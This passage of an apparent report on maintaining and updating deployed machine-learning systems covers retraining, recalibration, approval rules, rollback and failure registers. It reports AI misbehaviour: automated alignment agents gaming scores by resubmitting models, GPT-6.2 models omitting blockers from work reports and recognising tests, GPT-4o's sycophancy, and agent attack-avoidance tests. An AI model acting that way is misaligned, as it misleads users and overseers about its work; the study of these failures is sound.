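A second study looked at agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 2,740 recorded runs. Of these, 2,199 showed how to complete ordinary tasks. Another 460 showed how to complete a task while avoiding a hazard, such as a fake website or a misleading pop-up. In the remaining 81, the agent refused because the request was harmful or there was no safe way to fulfil it.

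The researchers generated most of the tasks automatically. Many attempts were unusable, so they kept runs for about half of the 4,344 ordinary tasks and half of the 914 hazardous ones. The next table shows how different mixtures of data affected the model. "Attacks avoided" is the share of tests on a separate benchmark in which the agent did not complete a harmful action.

| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks avoided |
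|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three types | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| All three types, then further practice on ordinary tasks | 54.2% | 64.3% |

The 81 refusals made up 3% of the data but accounted for most of the safety gain. Without them, the share of attacks avoided fell from 66.3% to 13%. Replacing the hazard examples with more refusals did not make the agent any safer and made it worse at ordinary tasks. For this kind of retraining, finding the right examples seems to matter more than collecting many.

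The last row shows how much the model forgot during further training. It lost 2 of the 61 points it had gained in avoiding attacks after more reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for completing tasks. This agrees with Plaut's result, although the two studies measured different things. The benchmark also counts an attack as avoided if the agent refuses, gets stuck or fails by accident, so the table does not show how often the agent finished its work safely. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to the amount of further training they tried. Months of later updates could have a larger effect.

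### Testing the new model

A retrained model must do better than the old one under the new conditions. It must also still handle the old kinds of cases if other sites use the same model or the old conditions might return.

In the invented example, the team can test both models on cases that are newer than the training data. The answers for cases from weeks 5 and 6 arrive by the end of week 10, which gives the team about 2,000 test cases. The old model should get about 280 of these wrong and the new one about 180, a difference far too large to be chance. The team learns little about small groups from this test. A group that makes up 2% of the cases would have only 40, and if the old model's error rate on them were 8%, it would get about three wrong. Even if the new model's error rate were twice as high, the team would probably not notice.

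The average also hides new errors on cases the old model got right. A fall from 140 errors a week to 90 could mean the new model corrects 50 errors and makes no new ones, or that it corrects 70 and makes 20 new ones. In the second case, the new model may be harder to introduce, because staff have learned when to distrust the old one and will not expect the new mistakes. The team should compare the old and new models case by case as well as by group. Singh and colleagues found a subgroup for which full retraining made predictions much worse, though it improved them overall.

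Retraining can also improve one model but harm the system around it. Wang and Machida, in *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining*, describe a system in which one model estimates distances from camera images and a second uses these estimates to locate cars. Retraining reduced the average error of the distance estimates, so testing the first model alone would have shown an improvement. But the second model became worse at detecting cars, because it had learned to work with the old estimates, including their typical errors.

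One response is to retrain a component only when the final output becomes unacceptable. Wang and Machida compared this with retraining each component as soon as its own performance drops too far. In their mathematical model, either policy could keep the system usable more of the time, depending on the conditions. They found little data on how quickly models decay and recover, so they had to assume these rates, and their results cannot show which policy a real operator should choose.

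The second model may belong to a different company, which makes joint testing harder. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital whose software scores each patient's risk before an operation. Another supplier's system uses the scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system then receives scores outside the range its maker tested, so it may miss patients who are getting worse.

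### Obtaining approval

The two weeks in the invented example cover only testing and an internal decision. The bank's validation takes four weeks, and some products also need permission from a regulator.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device can require a new application. To let manufacturers update AI software without repeating this process, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is its current guidance, in its final version of August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe:

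1. the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. how it will develop, test and introduce them
3. what effects they could have.

The FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. For example, a maker of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new hospitals and commit to a minimum accuracy for each type of scanner. According to the National Law Review, the plan should cover data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures.

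Some changes still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). But a plan does not have to predict the exact shift. The X-ray company could commit to retraining whenever accuracy drops at a hospital, without knowing when or why that will happen.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under the Act's definition, which appears in SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation*, a change is substantial if it meets both of these conditions:

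1. the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment
2. it affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose.

Article 43 also allows a system to keep learning in use without a new assessment, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

How this applies to routine retraining is uncertain. Schnurr describes a personnel department that regularly retrains its applicant-screening model on the latest 12 months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but the model's relative accuracy across demographic groups may change. Whether the retrained model needs a new assessment depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, so a provider has good reason to describe future retraining broadly from the start. This also matters to buyers, because a company that substantially modifies another firm's high-risk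 system may take on the provider's legal duties.

None of this is binding yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The European Commission's *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission was still preparing them in June 2026.

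### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

In week 12, the site might send a tenth of its cases to the new model, then half, then all of them. Staff watch for missing inputs, complaints and sudden changes in the share of cases that the model flags. They cannot measure its live error rate that week, because the correct answers take four weeks to arrive. Even with immediate answers, 100 cases would be too few to show an improvement. The new model should get about nine of them wrong where the old one would have got 14, and chance could easily produce that difference.

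A site where errors are more dangerous could instead run the new model in shadow mode, where it makes predictions on live cases but nobody acts on those predictions. This removes most of the risk to the people concerned, but adds at least four weeks if the site wants to measure errors.

The team also needs to be able to restore the old model. It should keep that model together with the software that prepares its inputs and the cut-offs that staff apply to its outputs, since the old model may fail if it receives inputs in a new format. Restoring it would bring back an error rate of 14%, so this helps only if the new model's error rate is higher. It also becomes harder once other systems have adapted to the new model. If the ward in Schnurr's example had adjusted its alarms to the new risk scores, bringing back the old scores would disrupt the alarms again.

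### Making retraining faster

An organisation can avoid much of this delay by storing its cases and recording the correct answers as they arrive. Suppose the invented site had always done this. If the shift began at least eight weeks before the decision to retrain, the site would already have four weeks of labelled cases from the new conditions. It could skip the first two steps and release the new model after four weeks instead of 12, avoiding 400 errors that would have cost $16,000.

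If conditions changed again after 26 weeks, however, the faster process would still lose money. The new model would serve for 22 weeks and save $44,000, less than the $60,000 it cost. Even a model that was ready immediately would save only $52,000, so the site would have to make retraining cheaper as well as faster. A prepared pipeline would probably do both, since the team would no longer have to build the software and collect the data each time.

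The most extreme way to save time is to let a model learn continuously from its users. The Oxford article argues that this would undermine safety testing, because users would soon have a different model from the one evaluators tested. It gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses a suspicious request. Users who object often have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction may gradually stop refusing. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Developers still update leading language models in separate versions.

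Automation can shorten the search for a good training method. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an AI agent that fine-tunes language models with little human involvement to reduce failures such as flattery and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests a similar approach on ten failures, including deception, invented facts and leaks of private information.

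For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to choose their next experiments. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

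The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark score fails to improve. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

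For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the best idea from human researchers.

Chen and colleagues had asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison shows that agents can try many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour each, but not that they have better ideas.

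In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples, and the unfinished model trained on them scored 65% in an automated safety audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%. This suggests that fast repairs are possible on large models too, at least for failures that developers can already measure.

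The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### What still cannot be hurried

At the invented site, automated researchers could shorten the week of training and perhaps some of the testing, but the correct answers would not arrive any sooner. A company that needs data from December would still have to wait until December. The site cannot always use stored data instead, because cases from before the shift do not show the new relation between inputs and answers.

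Good tests also take time to build. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, so each failure needs several tests, and for a new failure someone first has to develop them. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days, and each experiment then takes days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues fear that safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

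Research is hardest to speed up when people cannot easily check its results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to deceive anyone. A developer can delay the release and try another method if the first visibly fails, but will release the model with unjustified confidence if the method only seems to work. A faster process will bring that release forward.

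## Adjusting or restricting a system without retraining it

While the hypothetical site waits 12 weeks for its new model, it can try to reduce the 60 extra errors a week. The table lists the options from the smallest change, a minor correction to the model's output, to the largest, which is to stop using the model.

| Measure | When it suits | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the probabilities | The model still ranks cases well, but all its risks are too low or too high | Predicted and actual rates agree overall but not within groups |
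| Move the decision threshold | Ranking is good, but the system flags too many or too few cases | Staff ignore the flags, or missed cases turn up below the threshold |
| Change the instructions | A language model can behave as intended but does not do so by default | The old behaviour returns in some tasks |
| Return to an earlier version | An update caused the problem | The problem continues after the return |
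| Send some cases to people | Errors are concentrated in cases that staff can pick out in advance | A queue forms, or reviewers almost always agree with the model |
| Restrict use | Staff can recognise the risky conditions before the system acts | Errors stay high in the permitted conditions |
| Switch off | The system does worse than whatever would replace it | The replacement makes more errors or cannot cope with the work |

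### Correcting the probabilities

Kawasaki disease is an inflammation of the blood vessels that mainly affects children under five and can leave bulges (aneurysms) in the arteries of the heart. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model that estimates a child's risk of medium or giant aneurysms from seven routine measurements. Such aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of the children at the hospital in Suzhou where they developed the model, and in 9.7% at a second hospital, in Fuzhou.

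Suppose that a model gives correct probabilities at the first hospital and that the second differs only in how common the aneurysms are, which would be pure label shift. The odds that a child with measurements x has an aneurysm are

P(aneurysm | x) / P(no aneurysm | x) = [P(x | aneurysm) / P(x | no aneurysm)] × [P(aneurysm) / P(no aneurysm)]

Under label shift the first factor on the right stays the same. The second rises from 0.024/0.976 to 0.097/0.903, which is an increase by a factor of 4.37. Every child's odds therefore rise by that factor, and since the natural logarithm of 4.37 is about 1.47,

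log-odds at the second hospital = log-odds at the first hospital + 1.47

A predicted risk of 1% becomes about 4%, 5% becomes about 19%, and 20% becomes about 52%. To make this correction, the second hospital needs only its own aneurysm rate, which it may be able to measure without matching outcomes to individual predictions.

The real model needed a correction in the other direction because it predicted far too many aneurysms at both hospitals, including nearly five times the actual number in Fuzhou. It overpredicted because aneurysms are rare, but the researchers had trained it on artificially balanced data in which 49% of the cases had one. They recalibrated it in Fuzhou by adding a constant to every child's log-odds, and the Brier score fell from 0.241 to 0.089. The AUC stayed at 0.689 because adding the same amount to every case does not change their order.

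After this correction, the predicted number of aneurysms matched the actual number exactly, but the researchers chose the constant using the same 443 children, so the match is not evidence of success. The new Brier score is also less impressive than it looks, since giving every child a risk of 9.7% would have scored 0.088. The correction removed a gross overestimate, but the model can improve on the hospital's average only by ranking the children, which it does only moderately well.

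A slightly more flexible correction also changes how far apart the predictions are. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, write it as

new log-odds = a + b · old log-odds

The Kawasaki researchers adjusted only a and left b at 1. In Fuzhou the best value of b would have been about 0.7, which means the model's high predictions were too high and its low ones too low. With b at 0.7 and a set so that a 10% risk stays the same, a 40% risk falls to 28% and a 2% risk rises to 3.3%. Because b was not adjusted, the corrected model still overestimated the risk for children whose predicted risk was above 20%.

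The same figures are a rough test of the label-shift assumption. Under pure label shift, the best b and the AUC should be the same at both hospitals. Both were lower in Fuzhou than in Suzhou (0.7 versus 0.94 for b, and 0.689 versus 0.732 for the AUC), so more than the aneurysm rate may have changed. But the Suzhou test data contained only 16 children with aneurysms and the Fuzhou data 43, so chance could explain either difference.

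### Why recalibration fails under outcome shift

Zhang and colleagues do not know why aneurysms were four times as common in Fuzhou. They mention genetic differences and how quickly doctors recognise and treat the disease as possible reasons. The reason matters, because adding 1.47 to every child's log-odds is right only if they have all risen by the same amount.

The correction gives children the wrong risks if the whole increase instead comes from one district, which sends the hospital a quarter of its patients, and the model has no information about where children live. Children whose predicted risk at the first hospital would have been 2.4% all get a corrected risk of 9.7%. Outside the district their true risk is still 2.4%, so the corrected figure is about four times the true risk. In the district their true risk would have to be 31.6% to produce the same average, so the corrected figure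 is less than a third of the true risk. The predicted total is still exactly right, so a hospital that checked only the total would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

Changing b does not help, because any formula that uses only the old prediction gives two children with the same old prediction the same new one. The hospital could find the error by comparing predicted and actual rates in each district. It would then need to add the district to the model or refit the model by estimating all its coefficients again.

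Neither recalibration nor refitting is consistently better in studies that compare them. Reynard and colleagues report that Siregar and colleagues found similar improvements from many methods of updating a model of deaths after heart surgery. Strobl and colleagues found the same for prostate cancer, except that a random forest did much worse than the other methods. By contrast, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Vergouwe and colleagues on a statistical procedure for choosing between updates. The procedure sometimes resulted in revising all the coefficients instead of only the constant, even when samples were small.

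These findings are compatible, since many updates may bring similar gains on average even if a simple correction is not enough at a particular hospital. For two of the three models at the veterans' hospitals described earlier, for example, recalibration made the probabilities reliable again but did not restore accuracy.

Recalibration needs less data than a larger update. Reynard and colleagues plan to update T-MACS, a decision aid for patients with chest pain, and to try adding new variables to it. Using a rule of ten outcome cases per variable, they estimate needing at least 170 patients with heart attacks. Since 6.9% of patients so far have had heart attacks, that means 2,464 patients in total. By the same rule, estimating only the two recalibration parameters, a and b, would require 20 patients with heart attacks, or about 290 patients in total. A hospital that sees 100 patients with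 chest pain a week could recalibrate after three weeks but would wait almost six months for the larger update.

Jenkins and colleagues describe a method by Booth and colleagues for diseases in which survival is improving. It estimates the effect of each variable from all the data but sets the overall level of risk from a recent period only. Setting the level from the full dataset would leave it out of date from the start. For example, if an outcome has become steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years of data will predict the right level of risk for the middle of that period but too low a level for today.

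### Moving the decision threshold

Staff often act on a cut-off rather than on the predicted probability itself. T-MACS estimates the probability that a patient has an acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Patients with an estimate below 2% count as very low risk, and doctors can send them home after one blood test. In the original study, 40% of patients were in this group.

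If the odds of the syndrome doubled and nothing else changed, a patient with a predicted risk of 1.9% would have an actual risk of 3.7%, and the hospital would send home people with almost twice the risk it had meant to accept. The hospital could correct the probabilities and keep the cut-off at 2%, or leave them alone and lower the cut-off to about 1%. The same patients would go home either way. Moving the cut-off is simpler, but the displayed probabilities stay wrong, which matters if doctors use them for anything else.

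It follows that recalibration on its own may change no decisions at all. In the Kawasaki calculation, a cut-off of 5% on the old probabilities and one of 19% on the corrected probabilities select exactly the same children. A team that recalibrates therefore has to decide again where the cut-off should be. If the probabilities are right, the cheapest choice is

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

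so that if a missed case is nine times as costly as a false alarm, staff should act at 10%.

A threshold also reflects how many false alarms staff would accept to catch one more case. Zhang and colleagues used this to work out when their model was useful in Fuzhou. Using the model was better than both treating every child and treating none only at thresholds between 7% and 22%. A doctor with a threshold of 7% would accept about 13 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and a doctor with a threshold of 22% would accept between three and four.

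Staff soon notice when a threshold is too low, because they get too many alerts. A threshold that is too high can go unnoticed for a long time, since usually nobody investigates the cases the model did not flag. An operator who raises a threshold should therefore find the correct answers for a random sample of the cases below it.

### Changing a language model's instructions

An operator can adjust a language model that writes text by changing its standing instructions, the text it receives before each conversation. Such a model usually has no single probability that the operator could correct instead. Changing the instructions takes effect immediately, without changing the model's parameters. It suits problems that someone can describe in words, including some kinds of outcome shift. For example, if a company offers a translation model in a region with a different word for soft drinks, it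 can add a line giving that word.

In November 2026, OpenAI used instructions to address a harder problem. Its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often failed to mention an obstacle they had met, such as a missing file, in their reports on finished work. A user who reads such a report may think the work is complete when it is not. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

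OpenAI's developer guide suggests instructions for long tasks that might help. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, they tell the model to state its assumptions, to stop and ask when it is blocked, and to check with the user before any irreversible action. A company that runs the models in its own software has to add these instructions itself.

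A developer still has to test whether this wording makes the reports more complete. One way is to remove a file from some tasks, run the agent on them with and without the wording, and count how many reports in each case mention the missing file. Because these models often recognise tests, the developer would be wise to also compare some reports from real work with the logs.

Instructions written for one model can also be unsuitable for its successor. The same guide advises developers who move to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider old instructions such as "be concise". The previous model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers, but GPT-6.2 Astra is brief by default, so the same instruction may make its answers too terse.

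### Returning to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions and then withdrew the new version. The company gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

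OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched early use over the following two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions, which by its account quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that free users had the old version back and paying users were still waiting. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

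The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. A model that pleases people too much may score well on user ratings, so an operator who waits for ratings to fall before rolling back may act too late.

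The old version could solve the problem because the update had caused it, and the users were the same as the week before. When the world has changed instead, an older model won't help and may do worse, because it learned from even older data. The invented site is in that position, unless its errors began with a recent update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI said that besides rolling back the update, it would change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy.

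### Sending some cases to people

Suppose a model decides 1,000 cases a week at a site and gets 32% wrong in a subgroup of 200. People then take over that subgroup, with an error rate of 8% and at a cost of $5 a case, while the model continues to decide the other 800.

Review cuts errors in the subgroup from 64 a week to 16, and total errors from 140 to 92. Based on the original test, the site expected 80 errors a week, so extra errors fall from 60 a week to 12. Over the 12-week wait, that is 144 extra errors instead of 720. Review costs $1,000 a week and avoids 48 errors that would have cost $1,920, so it saves money from the first week.

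The next table compares the weekly cost of several arrangements, including the cost of errors. The last column shows the weekly cost at $400 per error instead of $40.

| Who decides | Errors per week | Cost of review | Total at $40 per error | Total at $400 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old model, all cases | 140 | $0 | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| People the subgroup, the old model the rest | 92 | $1,000 | $4,680 | $37,800 |
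| People, all cases | 80 | $5,000 | $8,200 | $37,000 |
| The retrained model, all cases | 90 | $0 | $3,600 | $36,000 |

If each error costs $40, people should handle only the subgroup, because reviewing the other 800 cases would take $4,000 of work a week to avoid 12 errors costing $480. If each error costs $400, those 12 errors cost $4,800, so having people handle every case until the new model is ready is slightly cheaper.

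Review also weakens the financial case for retraining. Without review, the retrained model saves $2,000 a week and pays for itself in 30 weeks of use. With review in place, the retrained model avoids only two more errors a week, worth $80, and makes the $1,000 of weekly review unnecessary. It then saves $1,080 a week and takes about 56 weeks to recover its $60,000 cost. If the site plans to use the system for one more year, the new model would serve for 40 weeks and save $43,200, which is less than it costs, so review alone would be the better choice. Over two years, retraining would still save about $39,000 more than it costs.

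All this assumes that the reviewers have an error rate of 8%. Review is still worthwhile at higher rates, as long as they get fewer than 39 of the 200 cases (19.5%) wrong. But the 8% figure is for people who reach their own decision. Reviewers who see the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it, especially when they are in a hurry.

The site can check for this without waiting four weeks for correct answers. If the model is wrong in 32% of cases and the reviewers in only 8%, the reviewers must be right where the model is wrong, and so disagree with it, in at least 24% of cases. If they overrule it in only 5%, they are mostly approving its mistakes, unless the model has suddenly improved. To make the comparison, the site has to keep running the model on the subgroup in the background. This also shows whether the original problem persists.

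Reviewers can also run out of time. If the subgroup grew to 300 cases a week and the staff could still handle only 200, there would be a backlog of 400 cases after four weeks. The site would then have to hire more people, accept the delay or return some cases to the model.

The site must also be able to identify cases in the subgroup before anyone decides them. If its sorting rule finds only 160 of the 200, review avoids about 38 errors a week instead of 48. Many systems instead send human reviewers the cases with the lowest model confidence scores. That works well for borderline cases but is less reliable after a shift, because the scores are based on patterns in the old data and may be high for wrong answers on unfamiliar cases.

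### Restricting use or switching off

When no reviewer is available, or the system acts too fast for one, the operator can limit where, when or on what the system runs, as Waymo has done with its driverless taxis. A restriction improves the error statistics by removing the difficult cases from them. If the invented site refused to handle the subgroup, its error rate would fall from 14% to 9.5%, but 200 people a week would get no decision. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to those people, so the operator should count refused cases alongside errors.

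A restriction needs a boundary that the system or its staff can recognise in time. A rule against driving on flooded roads is of little use if the vehicle can't tell a flood from a puddle. A cruder rule that is easy to apply, such as halting service during heavy rain, may then be safer, although it also stops many safe trips. Errors inside the permitted area should fall back to about the level seen in testing. If they don't, the boundary is in the wrong place or the problem is more general than the operator thought.

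Switching a system off is the right choice when it does worse than its replacement, and its error count alone doesn't show that. For doctors in Fuzhou who would treat only at a risk above 22%, the Kawasaki model was no better than treating nobody, so they would have lost nothing without it. At the invented site, people would make 60 fewer errors a week than the model. But if each error costs only $40, switching the model off would still cost the site $2,600 a week more than leaving it running unchanged.

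That calculation holds only if a replacement exists. If the site dismissed its human decision-makers when it bought the model, it may not find anyone to take over 1,000 cases next Monday. An operator who wants to be able to switch a system off has to pay some people to stay in practice, even while the system is working well.

### Preventing a temporary fix from becoming permanent

Once review has reduced the extra errors from 60 a week to 12, the site has less reason to hurry to retrain. For a system with one year left, keeping the fix and cancelling the retraining would be a sound decision, as the figures above show. But the fix may stay in place without anyone deciding to keep it, even as the conditions that justified it change. For example, the subgroup may grow, the reviewers may get less careful, or the system may start making extra errors on a second group.

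Medical models can go many years without an update. Jenkins and colleagues note that updates are rare, arbitrarily timed and usually dependent on funding. EuroSCORE, a widely used model of the risk of death from heart surgery, soon became outdated as surgery improved, but its successor did not appear until 13 years after the original. Long gaps are avoidable, since QRISK, which predicts heart disease and strokes, is now updated every year.

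A simple defence is to give each fix an expiry date and a named owner, who must renew, replace or end it by that date. The owner needs the authority to pay for retraining or switch the system off, since otherwise they can only renew the fix. The plan for T-MACS is similar. At the request of patient representatives, the researchers would update the model only every three months during the first year, with a meeting each quarter, and then let it update after every patient.

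It also matters what happens if the owner misses the expiry date. If the review at the invented site lapsed, the model would handle the subgroup again and the extra errors would return to 60 a week. It would be safer for those cases to wait until somebody decides. Week 16 would be a sensible expiry date because the first correct answers for the new model's live predictions arrive then, four weeks after its release. The site could then check how the model does on the subgroup before ending the review.

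Expiry dates matter for small corrections too, because a correction made for the old model can distort the new model's predictions. Suppose the hospital in the Kawasaki calculation retrains its model on local data, and the new model correctly estimates a child's risk at 19%. If the software still adds 1.47 to the log-odds, the doctor will see a risk of 50%.

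## Recording how the system fails

Temporary fixes are easier to renew, replace or end if somebody has written down what each one is for. A failure register records this for every known way a system fails. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts such records from older branches of engineering, where staff report each failure, analyse it, correct it and check that the correction worked.

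### What an entry contains

Staff first have to agree on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and count it as a success when a system detects a gap in its evidence and hands the case to a person. They also consider failures that involve more than the model. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current and a technician follows it. If staff recorded only the language model's error, the outdated procedure would stay in the database.

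The next table is a full entry for the subgroup at the invented site. It uses the figures from earlier sections and adds the assumption that the subgroup consists of cases referred by a partner agency.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The case comes from the partner agency (source code P), as about 200 cases a week do |
| Example | Saved case P-0417: the model clears it, but the correct answer is "flag". The file includes the inputs as the model received them, the model version and the cut-off |
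| Frequency | 32% of partner cases, or 64 errors a week without a safeguard. The estimate comes from 80 labelled cases, with a 95% range of 22% to 42%, or 44 to 84 errors a week |
| Severity | $40 per error; the 48 extra errors cost $1,920 a week |
| Suspected cause | Unfamiliar inputs, since the training data seem to contain few partner cases. Nobody has yet ruled out outcome shift |
| Current safeguard | Staff decide all partner cases without seeing the model's answer, which cuts errors to about 16 a week. Expires in week 16 |
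| Owner | Head of case review, who can pay for retraining or switch the model off |
| Test for closing | The retrained model gets at most 44 of 400 new partner cases wrong, and does no worse than the old model on other cases |
| Measure again if | The model, the intake software or the agency's form changes |

The frequency field needs a denominator. Twenty complaints a month could mean that the system fails in one of every ten relevant cases or one of every 10,000. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident stories to classify causes but not to calculate rates. Depending on the system, the denominator could be miles driven, hours of work or calls to a software tool. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the saved example should include a count, such as seven failures in 20 runs.

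The number of cases in the closing test also matters. With an 11% error limit and 400 cases, a model with a true error rate of 9% on partner cases would pass about 93% of the time, and one that still got 16% wrong would pass less than 1% of the time. With only 40 cases, the worse model would pass about 20% of the time.

### Finding failures by reading, testing and listening

Reading a random sample of cases requires no theory about where the system fails. If a failure affects a share p of all cases, a sample of n cases contains at least one example with probability

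1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including a failure that affects one case in 100, but only a 33% chance if the failure affects one in 1,000.

Experts can look for rarer failures by deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as leaving a field blank, planting an error in a document or making a software tool stop responding. Pan and colleagues compare this to accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under extra stress so that it fails sooner. As with OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, the results do not show how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

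Users run into situations that no tester thought of, but their reports may never reach anyone who can act on them. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, even experienced researchers struggle to work out where to send a report. Companies that receive reports do not share them by default, so someone who finds a flaw common to many models has to contact each developer separately. An operator can at least make reporting easy on its own site and save the inputs with each report so that staff can reproduce the failure.

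### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

Software can also search labelled cases for subgroups with many errors. SHIFT does this for tabular data and summarises the subgroup it finds as a set of simple rules, which could serve as a first draft of the triggering condition. The draft may need correcting, because in simulations by Singh and colleagues SHIFT identified the true subgroup with an accuracy of 73.7% for outcome shift and only 41.9% for covariate shift.

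Images have no columns to sort by. *HiBug2* (2025) divides most methods for finding patterns of failure in images into two families. One groups the failures and then describes each group. The other labels every image with attributes, such as "night" or "snow", and then looks for combinations with many errors.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a method of the first kind, which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. It has three steps:

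1. A model trained on both data and text converts each case into a list of numbers, so that images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm groups cases that are alike in content, correct answer and predicted answer, so each group tends to contain one kind of error.
3. The software describes each group with phrases whose numbers are close to those of the group.

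A test of Domino covered 1,235 settings with known weak subgroups, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting, the subgroup was rare in the training data, the model had learned a misleading shortcut, or many of the training labels were wrong. Domino found only 36% of the subgroups, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found.

A group that the software finds is also only a hypothesis. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers checked the descriptions on further photographs. The researchers counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points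 below its average for that object. Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from another method, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only Domino's lead over the random collections was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted its group did not indicate whether it was correct. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all groups from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the software picks out the failures within a category and leaves out the successes. A group might consist of photographs of broccoli on pizza even though the model handles most such photographs well. Three students who saw the same group all agreed on its description only a quarter of the time. Staff should therefore measure the error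 rate on new cases that fit a description before adding it to the register.

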